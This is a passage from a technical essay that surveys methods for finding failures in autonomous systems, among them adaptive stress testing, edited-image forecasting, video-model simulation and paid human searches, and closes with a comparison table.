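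A version of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. It searched from 2,700 starting encounters and found ten in which ACAS X could fail while the older system, TCAS, did not, and 22 in which TCAS could fail while ACAS X did not. Developers could use the same comparison to look for defects introduced by a software update, such as the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. It would find that defect only if the simulator included stopped school buses and counted passing one as a failure.

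ACAS X's simulator had similar gaps. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the adversary could not find a collision caused by a noisy sensor or by a pilot who ignored the system.

Later work improved the search and applied it to autonomous vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds likelier failures than the tree search that Lee and colleagues used. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) searched without a measure of how close the system came to failing, which a tester may not know how to define. Their method still found collisions between a car and a crossing pedestrian in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none.

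Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress-tested a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their adversary steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with turns limited to 30 degrees and a penalty for abrupt changes. It observes only part of the simulation, so it has a memory of earlier observations. After training on 100 traffic situations, it caused a collision with the tested ship in 68 of them, compared with 58 for a version without memory. The researchers report that the adversary also works in other encounters and that further training can adapt it to a different collision-avoidance system.

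The reward encourages the other ships to steer towards an interception, so the 68% is not an accident rate. It was also measured on the training situations. But if an adversary transfers to a new system, repeating the search after each update would take much less work.

### Predicting failure from edited images

Some conditions are hard to simulate accurately and slow to set up on a real robot. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboART, which instead edits photographs to show such conditions. RoboART uses images from the start of ordinary episodes and the policy's usual success rate, but no recorded failures.

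The tester lists changes to the surroundings, such as blue lighting or a person near the table. An image generator applies each change to about 100 photographs, and a second model checks the results. RoboART then measures how far each edited image is from ordinary ones in the policy's internal features, and flags those beyond a threshold. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, RoboART sets the threshold so that it flags about 35% of ordinary images. It then forecasts the success rate under each change as the share of edited images it doesn't flag. For example, if it flags 90 of 100 images with a raised table, it forecasts a 10% success rate.

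Majumdar and colleagues compared these forecasts with more than 500 real grasping attempts across 12 changes and two policies. The forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. They correctly predicted that one policy would cope with a person standing nearby but not with a different table height. Changing the table height cut that policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%. The researchers had trained it on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many places, so a tester might have expected it to tolerate a table a few centimetres higher or lower.

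They then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts. Retraining made the policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions. The policy also became two to five times as successful under other lighting and background colours where they had collected no new demonstrations, probably because those failures shared a cause.

Like some monitors trained only on successes, RoboART assumes that failure is likely when an image is unfamiliar. Replacing the edited images with real photographs did not make the forecasts more accurate, which suggests that this assumption causes much of the error. However, there were only about 20 photographs per condition. RoboART also uses only the start of an episode. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect changes the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

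### Running the policy inside a generated video

A later Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), simulates whole episodes from an edited image. A video model predicts what the robot's four cameras would show after each planned movement, and the policy plans its next movement from those generated images. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy.

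For the most closely examined version, the video model correctly ranked new objects as the most damaging change, followed by new backgrounds and then added clutter. It also showed how the policy failed. When told to move an unfamiliar pink brush, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. RoboART could have forecast a low success rate for the brush, but not that the robot would reach for the banana.

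Choromanski and colleagues also searched for dangerous behaviour, without needing a log of similar accidents. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and used a language model to discard scenes that were too simple. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when they rebuilt both scenes with props.

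The videos lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, especially when the robot handled small objects. The model also predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. A tester therefore has to check on real hardware that a failure isn't an error of the video model.

By mid-2026, video models could compare policies very accurately. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its simulated scores and real ones. This is good evidence that video models can rank policies by overall performance, but it doesn't show that they reproduce each policy's rare failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that errors in either the video model or the model that judges success can produce false passes and false failures. It recommends real-world checks on uncertain cases, which is close to how Parashar and colleagues use their hardware runs.

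### People who look for confident mistakes

People can bring in knowledge that is in neither the log nor the simulator. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier for content such as hate speech would get wrong. Checking the cases where a classifier has low confidence finds many of its mistakes but misses the ones it makes with high confidence, which the researchers call "unknown unknowns". They therefore paid workers more for finding these, and the workers uncovered serious errors that ordinary checks tended to miss.

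The same idea could work for a driving policy. A person who has driven through a flood might suggest testing flooded roads even if the log contains only dry ones. People can also question the list of settings. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) proposes that humans and robots work together to challenge the assumptions behind a task. But people tend to search where they expect trouble, so the failures they find don't show how common each kind is. They also look for the failures that the payment rule rewards.

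ISO 21448 (SOTIF), a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or abilities are inadequate for the situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and it requires developers to look for those that are hazardous but unknown. When developers find one, they can address it by changing the system or restricting where it operates.

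The standard does not guarantee that a search will find every such scenario, and developers can combine several methods. Random testing run in parallel with a guided search can catch some of what the search misses, as can failure monitors that need no failure data.

### The limits of a search and the case for widening it

Each of these searches covers a chosen range of conditions and uses a chosen definition of failure. Suppose a robot's gripper pads wear smooth and it starts to drop heavy cans. If the wear doesn't show in the camera images, RoboMD gives the worn and new grippers the same position on its map, and RoboART can't represent the change at all. An adversary can't choose worn pads unless the simulator has a friction setting. Parashar and colleagues' real runs could reveal the problem only if the pads were already worn during testing. Even then, the Gaussian process would attribute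 the drops to the settings the tester had varied.

A search can run the policy in the right conditions and still miss a failure if its definition of failure is too narrow. The robot that closed a laptop on a pair of scissors would have passed a test that checked only whether the laptop was closed. Choromanski and colleagues noticed the danger because they were looking for unsafe behaviour as well as unfinished tasks.

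The earlier problem of two policies with identical logs also applies to tests in a simulator. Testing on roads with two stretches side by side can distinguish P from Q, but no simulator test can distinguish two policies that behave alike on every road the simulator can build and differ only when a pedestrian steps out.

However, a wider search can be useful without covering every possible cause. Modest searches found the arm's unreachable positions and the hand beside the red block, both of which were outside the records that a predictor would have learned from. The developer can also repair failures found this way before they harm anyone, which isn't possible with failures found in a deployment log.

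Widening the search to more settings multiplies the number of simulated runs. Parashar and colleagues' 900 starting positions are equivalent to a grid of 30 values for each of two settings. A third setting with 30 values would require 27,000 runs per level of disturbance, and a fourth would require 810,000. Majumdar and colleagues suggest widening the search in stages, by adding conditions similar to those with poor forecasts. This uses the tester's effort well, but it is more likely to find dangers related to the ones already found. To find unrelated dangers as well, a tester also has to try some conditions that no earlier result suggests.

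The table compares what each method requires and what it can find.

| Method | What it needs | What new failures it can find | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD | Labelled successes and failures | New configurations, mostly variations on logged ones | The initial runs and what the images and descriptions capture |
| Simulation with selected real runs | A simulator and a few dozen real runs | New configurations, and causes missing from the simulator | The settings varied and the risk score |
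| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and a model of likely disturbances | New configurations, behaviours and causes that the simulator can produce | The disturbances allowed and the failure event |
| Edited images | Ordinary images and the usual success rate | New configurations, without showing the behaviour | The list of changes and what the camera shows |
| Generated video | A video model trained on robot data | New behaviours, and causes visible on camera | The scenes generated, the video's accuracy and the judge |
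| Human search | People with a reason to find mistakes | Any of the three senses of "new" | What people think of and what they are paid to find |
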